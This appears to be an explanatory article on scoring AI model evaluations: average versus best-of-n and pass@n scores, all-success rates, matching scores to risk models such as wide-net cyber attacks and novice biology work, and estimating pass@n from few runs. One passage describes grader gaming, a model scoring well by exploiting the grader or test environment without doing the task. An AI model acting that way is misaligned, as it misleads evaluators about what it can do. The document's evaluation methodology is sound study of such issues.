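# Best-of-n and average scores in AI model evaluations: which to report, and how to tell selection from better answers

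## What do average, best-of-n and pass@n scores measure?

In an evaluation, an AI model attempts a set of tasks and a grader (a program, another model or a person) rates the results. Language models seldom give the same answer twice, so the score depends on how many times the model may try and which tries count. An evaluator can report the model's average score across tries, or let it try ten or a hundred times and count only the best one. Both scores are valid, but they can differ widely. Someone who will act on a single answer needs the average, while someone worried about an attacker with unlimited retries has reason to look at the best of many.

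An *attempt* is one independent run of a model on a task. Papers also call it a sample, a trial or an epoch.

### Why attempts differ

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature raises the chance of drawing an unlikely token, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely one. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so one different token near the start can lead to a different solution.

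A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents (models that work with tools over many steps) ten times per configuration on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from real software projects. At temperature zero, an agent using the open model Qwen3-32B solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best, with identical settings. Part of the cause is rounding. Computers do this arithmetic with limited precision, so the result can depend on the order of operations, which changes with the hardware and the workload. An analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, quoted on Willison's weblog, attributes most of the variation to server load, because servers group requests into batches whose size changes with the traffic.

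The agent's surroundings also vary between attempts. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 office tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, with a second language model simulating the customer. That model also samples its words, so both the customer's phrasing and the agent's actions differ across the 20 attempts at each task.

Each task has its own success chance, which is the share of attempts that would succeed if the model tried the task a great many times. These chances can vary widely within one benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three programming problems on which OpenAI's early coding model Codex had success chances of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

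### The scores

The *average score* is the mean result over attempts. On pass-or-fail tasks, it equals the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which papers call pass@1.

*Pass@n*, usually written pass@k in papers, is the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so pass@n for that task is $1-(1-p)^n$ (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025, *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*). A benchmark's pass@n is the mean over its tasks.

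The *all-success rate* is the chance that all n attempts succeed, or $p^n$ for one task. Researchers write it as pass^k, a notation from *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on simulated customer service. An agent that handles a request correctly only some of the time is of little use in that setting. In an example from Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent succeeds 75% of the time. Over three attempts, its all-success rate is about 42%, while its pass@3 is 98%.

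Both formulas require attempts that don't affect one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that earlier attempts must not change the external environment for later ones. For example, if an agent cancels an order on its first attempt, it can't cancel that order on its second. To prevent this, Li and colleagues reset the database and open a new session for every attempt.

In *best-of-n*, the evaluator draws n attempts, and a selector ranks them and keeps the top one. The best-of-n score is the score of that attempt. *Majority vote* takes the final answer that the most attempts agree on, without ranking them. It needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, and it works only when the right answer is the most common one.

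### The model, the selector and the scorer

Any score of this kind involves three roles. The model produces the attempts. The *selector* picks one of them. It can be a test suite, a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), an AI judge or a person. The *scorer* produces the figure the evaluator reports. The selector and scorer may be the same, and much confusion comes from reports that don't make clear whether they are.

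Best-of-n is the same as pass@n when the tasks are pass-or-fail and the grader that picks the best attempt also scores it. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) defines pass@n as the expected maximum of correctness over the attempts, with 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. Taking the maximum is equivalent to using a selector that finds a correct attempt whenever there is one. Chen and colleagues call this selector an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests, the small programs that check whether code does what it should. Pass@n therefore describes what a user would get only if the user could choose with a *perfect grader*, one that never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

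Users often have no tests for choosing among attempts. Chen and colleagues give the example of autocomplete, where a programmer types a description, no tests exist yet, and the tool should offer one suggestion. They measured the effect of selecting without tests on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts and the unit tests as selector, it solved 77.5%. When they instead selected the attempt whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, roughly the most likely attempt under the model, it solved 44.5%. Scoring was the same in all three cases, so the realistic selector achieved about a sixth of the perfect selector's gain. A related rule, which summed the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, could do slightly worse than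 a random pick.

The gap can be much wider. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses *coverage* for pass@n, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, and *precision* for how often a selector can find the correct attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, was given 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. As the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. With majority vote or a reward model as the selector, the largest improvement in the share of problems solved was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Nearly every problem had at least one correct attempt, but the usual selection methods failed to pick a correct answer for more than half of the problems.

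Pass@n is usually an upper limit on the performance a user gets, but in some settings a nearly perfect selector is available. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of automatic theorem proving, where a proof checker can test every attempt and so find a correct one whenever it exists. A person can also be the selector. Thrampoulidis and colleagues defend training for pass@n because users typically prompt a model several times and look through the answers for a good one. This argument holds when users can recognize a good answer on sight and are willing to look through n of them.

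### A worked example

For example, a model might make ten independent attempts at each of five tasks, with success chances of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0 per attempt.

| Chance on one attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 65% | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 10% | almost 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean: 30%** | **55%** | **7%** |

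The same model scores 30%, 55% or 7% on the same tasks, depending on the measure. The rise from 30% to 55% comes mostly from the second and third tasks. The first task had little room to improve, and ten attempts are too few to raise the score on the fourth by much.

The best-of-ten score can be anything up to 55%. Picking an attempt at random gives the average, 30%. Majority vote would do well on the first task but could do very badly on the third, where a single attempt succeeds one time in ten. If all the wrong attempts there give the same answer, the right answer gets a majority in only about one in 7,000 sets of ten attempts.

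As *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) points out, a benchmark's pass@n is an average of separate curves, one per task, so it depends on how the success chances are spread over the tasks as well as on their mean. Putting the 30% average straight into the formula ignores that spread and gives $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97%, which is far too high.

More attempts raise the score on these tasks to 73% at pass@100, but never past 80%, because the model has no chance of solving the fifth task. In real evaluations, Anthropic says, a task that a frontier model fails on every one of many attempts is usually broken. A model that gives every possible text at least some probability has a nonzero chance on every task, and Brown and colleagues observe that it would solve them all with unlimited attempts. A pass@n score therefore means very little unless n is reported with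 it.

### Two models with the same average

Two models with the same 30% average can differ on other metrics. For example, model A might have a 30% chance of solving every task, while model B always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest. Pass@2 is then 51% for A and 30% for B, and pass@10 is 97% for A and 30% for B. The all-success rate over ten attempts reverses the order, with nearly zero for A and 30% for B, so the choice of metric determines which model ranks higher.

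Real models come close to this simplified example. On Li and colleagues' office tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3% and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4%, which is well within the margin of error. But their pass@20 scores were 71.0% and 93.9%. Astra passed 231 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts and failed 147 on all 20, so its result never changed on about three quarters of the tasks. Kimi-K3 passed only 68 tasks on all 20 attempts and failed only 31 on all 20. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average of the 18 models, at 66.5%, but ranked ninth on pass@20.

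The choice doesn't always matter this much. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, ranked 20 models on olympiad-style mathematics, with 80 attempts per question. On the hardest of their four benchmarks, the rankings by pass@2 and by average accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.937 (1 would mean the same order), so the two scores ordered about six of the 190 pairs of models differently. But pass@2 allows only two attempts, and the rankings can differ more as n grows.

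Training can also move the two kinds of score in opposite directions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve but loses some that it used to solve only rarely. An evaluator with only the average would see the gain and miss the loss, and the reverse is true of pass@256.

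### What a higher best-of-n score can mean

Suppose that a model's reported score rises from 30% to 55% when the evaluator moves from one attempt to the best of ten.

A report that a model solved a problem in ten attempts may mean that at least one attempt succeeded. Pass@n establishes only this, even with a perfect grader. It doesn't measure whether someone without that grader could have identified the successful attempt.

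A best-of-n score above the average may mean that the chosen answer is better. The *selection gain* is how far the chosen attempt outscores the average attempt, according to the grader used to choose it. The *quality gain* is the part of the selection gain that an independent and accurate measure confirms. Codex-S's rise from 37.7% to 44.5% is a fair example of a quality gain, because the attempts were chosen by log-probability and the improvement was confirmed by unit tests that played no part in the choice.

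Or it may mean that the grader passed an attempt it should have failed. A grader's *false accept rate* is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and each further attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. Some of these false accepts are mistakes. Others come from *grader gaming*, where the model scores well by exploiting the grader or the test environment without doing the intended task. In the five-task example, any pass on the fifth task would be a false accept, because the model cannot do that task.

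A single attempt has not improved in any of these cases. The five success chances in the table are the same in every column, and only the number of attempts changed. Choosing settings that suit many attempts may even make a single attempt slightly worse. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 maximised pass@1 and 0.8 maximised pass@100. Brown and colleagues tested the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software issues, and found that it solved 56% of them with 250 attempts at each but only 15.9% with one.

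## When does a risk model call for a many-attempt score, and when for the average?

The choice between an AI model's average score and its score over many attempts depends on who would use the model to cause a given harm, and how. A *risk model* is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, with how many tries and at what cost. Carter Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, that a test of dangerous capabilities should start from a risk model that names the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, and the bottleneck that the AI model removes.

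The choice between scores depends mostly on the actor's situation. Pass@n fits an actor who can easily make many attempts and recognise a success, loses little by failing, and needs to succeed only once. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the right figure moves toward the average, and sometimes below it.

### How many tries are affordable?

Pass@n scores depend on the number of attempts, n, and researchers who test a model's safeguards also sometimes report an attack's success by number of attempts. Evaluators tend to pick a round number for n, but basing it on a budget is less arbitrary. One measure that takes money into account is *expected cost per success*, from Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*. It equals the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs.

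Irregular gives results for a state-of-the-art model on two of Irregular's own cyber challenges. One involved the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme. The model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. The other required the model to move from machine to machine through a network and exploit a publicly known vulnerability. The model succeeded in 4.16% of those runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

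Irregular argues that a model may have a capability and express it inconsistently, so failing 98 times out of 100 doesn't suggest a lack of skill as it probably would for a person. The remaining barrier is then the price of trying again, and many criminals can afford $224. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat challenges that a model solves only occasionally as practically solved. On this view, the step from 0% to 1% matters a great deal. A result of 0% means little unless the evaluator also reports the money spent, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one abandoned after $2.

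The arithmetic is correct, but the dollar figures are uncertain. The $224 figure is the mean cost of getting one success, which takes an average of 59 runs at a 1.7% success rate. An attacker would still have a 36% chance of no success after 59 runs, and would need to budget for 175 runs, or about $670, to be 95% sure of at least one. The success rates are also estimates from limited samples (4.16% is what one success in 24 runs would give). The next section covers how far off such estimates can be.

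The figures also depend on when the evaluator gives up on a run. Successful runs cost $2.87 and $7.15 on the two challenges, because the model stops once it reaches the goal, while a failing run continues to the step limit. That limit was 100 steps on the cheaper challenge and 1,000 on the more expensive one. An attacker could give up earlier. If nearly all successes on the second challenge come before a run has cost $10, cutting every run off at $10 lowers the expected cost per success from $965 to about $240.

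Irregular lists several limits of its cost-per-success measure. A sophisticated actor with good tooling may pay less per run than the evaluator did, and an unskilled one who can't reproduce the test setup may pay more. Prices fall, so a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and evaluators should rerun their tests or also report token counts. Live systems have defences that test environments lack. In some threat models, cost isn't the main barrier. Anyone can check the calculation, but the company has a commercial interest in the measure, because it sells evaluations and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reports the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

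Expected cost per success is the price of a run divided by the average score, so it doesn't depend on n, and halving the price has the same effect as doubling the success rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs simulated network attacks in which a model may use up to 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, one such run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. At those prices, $1,000 buys 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek.

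Those 840 runs help only if the model has some chance of success. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in AISI's simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the frontier when it came out. But on easier tasks, where DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both succeeded every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. So a fair comparison of two models for an actor on a budget gives each model as many attempts as the same money buys.

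### Can the actor recognise a success?

Suppose an actor asks a model for n answers, each of which is right with probability p, and can't tell which ones are right. If k of the n answers are right, one picked at random is right with probability k/n. The mean of k/n over many batches is p, so the actor's chance of success is p however many answers the model gives.

Pass@n climbs toward 100% over the same range, but this actor doesn't benefit. Generating more answers makes it more likely that at least one is right, but it also adds wrong answers in proportion, so a random pick is no more likely to be correct. Majority vote, where it works, does better than a random pick. An actor with an unreliable test falls between a random pick and pass@n, and a later section covers that case.

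Often the actor can find out whether an answer is right by trying it. In hacking this is nearly free, since an exploit either opens the system or doesn't. In other fields the test is the expensive part, so the cost of each try has to include it. Suppose a model's answers cost $1 each and 1% of them are right. If testing is free, a success costs $100 on average. If each test takes $2,000 of laboratory time, a success costs about $200,000, and counting only the model's bill would understate the cost by a factor of about 2,000.

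Recognizing success matters even more when a plan has several stages. Suppose a plan has three stages and each of the model's tries at a stage works 20% of the time. An actor who can check each stage before moving on needs five tries per stage on average, or 15 in all. With the same success rate per stage, an actor who learns only at the end whether the plan worked has a 0.8% chance of success per full pass, and so needs 125 passes on average, or 375 tries at single stages.

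### What does a failure cost?

In the cases so far, a failed attempt costs only money. Irregular describes a different kind of operation, in which a skilled group, often working for a state, attacks one specific live system. Such a group can't simply run the model 175 times, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders, lead them to harden the system, close the route of attack for good, or bring legal and political trouble.

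A short formula covers this case. Let p be the chance that one try succeeds and d the chance that a failed try ends the campaign. Call the chance of eventual success P. The next try succeeds with probability p. With probability $(1-p)(1-d)$ it fails but the campaign survives, and the attacker is back in the starting position, again with chance P. So $P = p + (1-p)(1-d)P$, and solving for P gives

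$$P = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}.$$

When p is 2%, P is 29% if one failure in twenty ends the campaign and 80% if one in two hundred does. If failures never end it, P is 100%, which is the limit of pass@n as n grows. If every failure ends it, P equals p, which is the average score. The choice between the two scores is therefore a matter of degree and depends on d, the chance that a failure ends the campaign.

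| Chance per try | d = 0 | d = 0.5% | d = 5% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 80% | 29% | 4% | 2% |
| 30% | 100% | 99% | 90% | 46% | 30% |
| 60% | 100% | over 99% | 97% | 75% | 60% |

A campaign's chance of success depends roughly on the ratio of d to p. When the two are about equal and p is small, the campaign succeeds about half the time. A plain pass@n can greatly overstate the chance of success. With p at 2%, pass@50 is 64%, but if each failure has a 5% chance of ending the campaign, the chance of success within fifty tries is only 28%. Allowing more than fifty tries adds just one percentage point, because by then the campaign has almost certainly either succeeded or been stopped by a failure.

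The formula assumes that p and d stay the same from try to try. It overestimates the attacker's chance of success if defenders patch the hole after a failed try, and underestimates it if the attacker learns from failures. The larger practical problem is that d depends on the target and its defenders, so you can't measure it by testing the model on an undefended system.

### Is one success enough?

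Pass@n suits a risk model in which one success is enough, just as a burglar needs only one unlocked window. Someone sending fraudulent messages wants as many victims as possible, so the average score is more useful, because multiplying it by the number of tries gives the number of successes. Pass@n would be the wrong figure there, because it counts a hundred successes the same as one. A hospital that uses a model to check drug doses, by contrast, needs every check to be right.

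If an attacker tries each of 10,000 systems once, the expected number of break-ins is 10,000 times the average success rate. Expected cost per success suits this kind of attacker, who moves on to new targets. Pass@n suits an attacker who keeps trying a chosen target, because the gain from retrying depends on that system's own success chance, and retries don't help if that chance is zero.

### Wide-net cyber attacks

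Cyber attacks on many weakly defended systems come closest to meeting all the conditions for a many-attempt score. Irregular calls this a wide-net threat model. The attackers have limited resources, can go after many targets and often retry the same one, and don't need any particular attack to work. Failed attempts have few consequences because it is hard to prove who was behind an attack and defenders have to pick out real threats from a lot of noise. Irregular is concerned that AI could let people who never had the skill run complex attacks in large numbers, whereas expert groups with money could already attack chosen targets.

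AISI's results show how the choice of score changes the interpretation of an experiment. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four subnets. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

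A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before.

The older version's success rate of 3 in 10 was already enough for an attacker who can make many attempts. If that is the true rate, a success takes 3.3 runs on average, and ten runs have a 97% chance of including at least one. Suppose a run cost $850, ten times AISI's price for Opus. A full takeover would then cost about $2,800 on average at 3 in 10 and $1,400 at 6 in 10, so the newer version halves the cost but barely changes what this attacker can achieve. The improvement matters much more to an attacker who may not get a second try. If half of all failures end the campaign,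 the chance of eventual success rises from 46% to 75%.

The average of 22 steps out of 32 doesn't show how likely either attacker is to succeed. An attacker who wants full control gains nothing from a run that stalls at step 22, though on a real network the earlier steps might themselves do harm. The average is more useful for tracking progress among models that never complete all 32 steps.

In all these runs, the model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and received no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. These conditions set d to zero in the formula. The result transfers to small, poorly protected networks, but for a bank with a security team watching the logs, d would still have to be estimated. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time incident response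 to its simulations, which would make that estimate possible. The models it tested were still making progress at the 100-million-token limit, so a larger budget per attempt would probably raise p.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Someone with no laboratory training who wants to use a model to make a virus can buy tokens as cheaply as the hacker can. But the attempts that matter happen at a lab bench, and each can take days or weeks. The novice also lacks the training to judge the model's answers well.

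Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this setting directly. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off (77 people). In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus, using harmless materials. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the criteria.

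Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI access (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. On cell culture, the group with AI did better (68.8% against 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI access raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

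The molecular cloning task shows how extra attempts can fail to help a user who can't judge them. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, and the models often gave them wrong ones. Those with AI access submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but they arrived at a correct request at about the same rate. They got more answers sooner but had no good way to choose among them. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise wrong or incomplete answers, whereas an expert can discard them.

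Even when the rules allow unlimited attempts, time and labor limit how many participants can make. Participants could have samples from the cloning task sequenced and see the results within 24 hours, which is a very good test of success and probably better than most novices working alone would have. But each sample took bench work to produce, so participants could complete only a limited number of cycles in eight weeks.

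So for novices the average is a much better estimate of risk than pass@n, though even the average on a written benchmark may be too high. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that such benchmarks are informative mainly when models do badly. A low score suggests little added risk, but a high one is ambiguous because the questions leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone, but writing a protocol doesn't show that someone could carry it out.

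The trial is weak evidence that AI gives novices no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were much lower, which left them only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are considerably stronger. Ho and Berg had warned in advance that laboratory trials can err in both directions. A trial overstates AI's help if it supplies equipment that a real attacker would have to obtain, as this one did, and understates it if a determined person would keep going longer than the trial lasts.

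The right score also depends on who is using the model. Musheno describes a project in which expert researchers used specialised models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They filtered the candidates by computer, made and tested nearly 300, and found 16 that worked. This success rate of about 5% was enough because the laboratory could test hundreds of designs and recognise a working one. For a well-equipped expert group, the relevant score is pass@n, where n is the number of candidates it can test.

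### AI research with measurable results

A best-of-n score suits the risk that AI systems could speed up their own development through work that produces a number anyone can check. For example, a model might rewrite a training program to run faster, and developers can time the program to see whether it does. A company with a large computing budget can run many attempts, and a failed attempt uses only some computing time. One success is enough, since the company can keep the faster program and use it everywhere.

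Gains can also compound, which a single pass@n score doesn't show. Suppose one attempt in twenty makes a program 5% faster and the rest do nothing. The average gain is then 0.25%, which looks negligible. But a company that runs 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that works. If it adopts that improvement and repeats the process on the faster program, ten such rounds make the program about 63% faster. This assumes that improvements don't get harder to find, which they normally would after a few rounds.

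The case for best-of-n depends on how reliably the measurement identifies the best attempt. A program can run faster because it skips part of the work, and a small gain may be noise. Much of research has no measurement as clear as running time. A researcher choosing which question to study, or judging whether an explanation is true, is closer to a novice who has many answers and can't tell which is best. The average score is the safer guide in those cases, unless someone can reliably pick out the good ideas. The choice of n also depends on how expensive each attempt is. If testing an idea means training a large model for a month, n may be only two or three, even for a rich company.

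### Rare harm across millions of ordinary runs

In the cases so far, someone is trying to succeed. Harm can also come from rare failures in ordinary use, such as a model deleting a database or sending private data to a stranger. These failures do damage without anyone selecting them, and n is the number of times people use the model.

Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one run out of a million. In a test of a thousand runs, the average rate of harm will almost certainly be zero. In a million runs of real use, the chance of at least one incident is 63%, and ten million runs a day would lead to an average of ten incidents daily. The expected number of incidents is the useful figure when each one is small and reversible, but the chance of at least one matters more when a single incident would be a catastrophe. To calculate either figure, you have to estimate a very small probability,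 which you can't do directly from a few hundred test runs (the next section covers ways around this).

An average over mixed outcomes can hide the risk of rare, catastrophic harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for this reason. Its example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. The paper reports safety separately, as the chance of a violation times its severity. This measure can still understate a disaster, because the severity scale gives the worst violations only four times the weight of minor ones.

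### When every run must go well

Extra attempts may not help someone who relies on a model to do a job. A customer who gets the wrong refund doesn't benefit if the agent would have got it right on one of the next four tries. Rabanser and colleagues studied this problem in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times, using GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench.

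One of their measures is *outcome consistency*. If the agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs at a task, the task scores $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, and the benchmark score is the mean over tasks. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score measures repeatability rather than success, so a buyer who wants to know whether an agent does its job every time still needs the all-success rate.

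Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low for all the models. Agents that can solve a task often fail on another run, so pass@n exceeds the all-success rate. Over the 24 months, accuracy improved a lot but overall reliability improved only a little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study covers two benchmarks with one agent setup for each, so results might differ with other setups. Still, the findings suggest that a high pass@n is not enough to show that an agent is ready to work alone.

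How much consistency a user needs depends on who, if anyone, checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. The programmer acts as the selector and can discard bad attempts. An agent that works unattended has no such reviewer. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

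For unattended agents, the choice between the average and the all-success rate depends on how much harm one error can do. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds with a 99% success rate will make about ten mistakes, and its chance of making none is about 0.004%. A shop that can correct ten wrong refunds should look at the average and the cost of each mistake. If a single error could do serious damage, the shop needs to know the chance that all 1,000 succeed.

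### Matching scores to risk models

| Risk model or use | Affordable tries | Can the actor recognise success? | Cost of a failure | Score to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-net attacks on poorly defended systems | Hundreds or more | Yes, almost for free | Little beyond the price of a run | Expected cost per success; pass@n for repeated tries at one system |
| Attack on one well-defended target | Few | Usually | May end the campaign | Chance of eventual success, from p and d |
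| Novice in a biology laboratory | Few at the bench | Poorly, before a physical test | Days or weeks of work | Average, preferably from trials with real novices |
| Expert laboratory that can screen candidates | Hundreds | Yes, by testing | One candidate | Pass@n, with n set by testing capacity |
| AI research with measurable results | As many as the computing budget allows | Yes, if the measurement is sound | Computing time | Best-of-n, with a separate check of the winner |
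| Rare harm in ordinary use | Millions of runs, whether or not anyone wants them | Not needed | Not applicable | Expected number of incidents and chance of at least one |
| Assistant whose user reviews each answer | One or a few | Yes, with some effort | The reviewer's time | Average, or pass@n for the few answers a user will read |
| Unattended agent, correctable errors | One per request | No | Cost of putting it right | Average, with the cost per error |
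| Unattended agent, serious errors | One per request | No | Possibly severe | All-success rate over the expected number of runs |

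## How can success over many attempts be estimated from a few runs?

A risk model may require pass@100, but evaluators can often make only ten or twenty runs of each task. Let N be the number of runs per task, and n the number of attempts the score allows. If n is no larger than N, a simple formula estimates pass@n, assuming only that the runs are independent. If n is larger, the evaluator has to extrapolate, and the result depends heavily on assumptions about the hardest tasks.

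### The standard estimator

The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to make ten attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success. That gives only a yes or no per task, and Chen and colleagues warn that the result can have high variance. They instead made 200 runs per problem, counted the successes, and calculated how often a random batch of n runs would include at least one. With c successes in N runs, there are $\binom{N}{n}$ possible batches, of which $\binom{N-c}{n}$ contain only failures. So

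$$\text{pass@}n = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

Suppose 2 of 20 runs succeed and n is 10. Of the 184,756 possible batches of 10 runs, 43,758 contain only failures, so the estimated chance of at least one success is 76%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the simpler formula $1-(1-p)^n$ gives 65%. This estimate is lower because the formula amounts to drawing the ten runs with replacement. The same run can come up twice, so batches tend to cover fewer different runs and miss both successes more often.

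The shortcut's estimate is too low on average because the pass@n curve flattens as p rises. Overestimating p by a few points raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it, so random errors don't cancel out. If the true success rate is 10%, pass@10 is 65%. Over many repetitions of a 20-run test, the shortcut would average 57%, while Chen and colleagues' formula would average 65%.

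The formula is right only on average, though. It gives 0% after no successes, 50% after one, 76% after two and 89% after three. When two runs succeed, the shortcut happens to give the true value and the formula gives too high an estimate. That overestimate offsets the formula's underestimate when no run succeeds.

The same reasoning works for tasks with a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs. Sort the N scores from lowest, $x_{(1)}$, to highest, $x_{(N)}$. The score in position i is the best of a batch if the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 scores below it. The expected best-of-n score is therefore

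$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, x_{(i)}.$$

For example, five runs might score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90. Of the ten possible pairs, 90 is the best score in four, 40 in three, 30 in two and 20 in one, so the expected best of two is 56. The average of the five runs is 38. If every score is 0 or 1, this formula becomes the formula for pass@n. The estimate is sensitive to outliers. Here the single score of 90 contributes 36 of the 56 points, and if that score is a grading error, the error carries into the estimate.

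### One task at a time

An evaluator has to apply these formulas to each task separately and then average the results, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does. Pooling all the runs first causes the error in the five-task example, where the 30% average gave a pass@10 of 97% instead of 55%. Chen and colleagues' formula has the same problem when applied to pooled runs. With 20 runs on each of the five tasks, about 30 of the 100 runs would succeed, and the formula would give 98%.

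Pooling and the shortcut err in opposite directions, both because the curve flattens. Pooling ignores real differences between tasks, as if every run were an attempt at one task of medium difficulty. The shortcut treats random variation in the observed rates as real, so the tasks seem to differ more than they do.

### How much can a few runs rule out?

Suppose a model fails all 30 of its runs at a task. The formula gives a pass@n of zero for every n up to 30, but the true success rate may be higher. The highest success rate p that would still produce 30 straight failures at least 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^{30} = 0.05$, which gives p = 9.5%. (Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this 95% upper bound.) At a success rate of 9.5%, pass@100 is over 99.99%. So after 30 failures, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 100 tries could still be anywhere from zero to almost 100%.

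Ruling out success over many attempts is expensive. To show with 95% confidence that pass@100 is below 10%, an evaluator would need 2,844 runs without a success. At $85 a run, the amount AISI paid for an Opus attack on its simulated network, that would cost over $240,000.

A few successes don't narrow the range much either. If Irregular's 4.16% success rate came from one success in 24 runs, the 95% confidence interval is 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost per success could be from $190 to $38,000. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 runs on AISI's simulated network. Those results are compatible with success rates of 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, so the apparent doubling could easily be chance.

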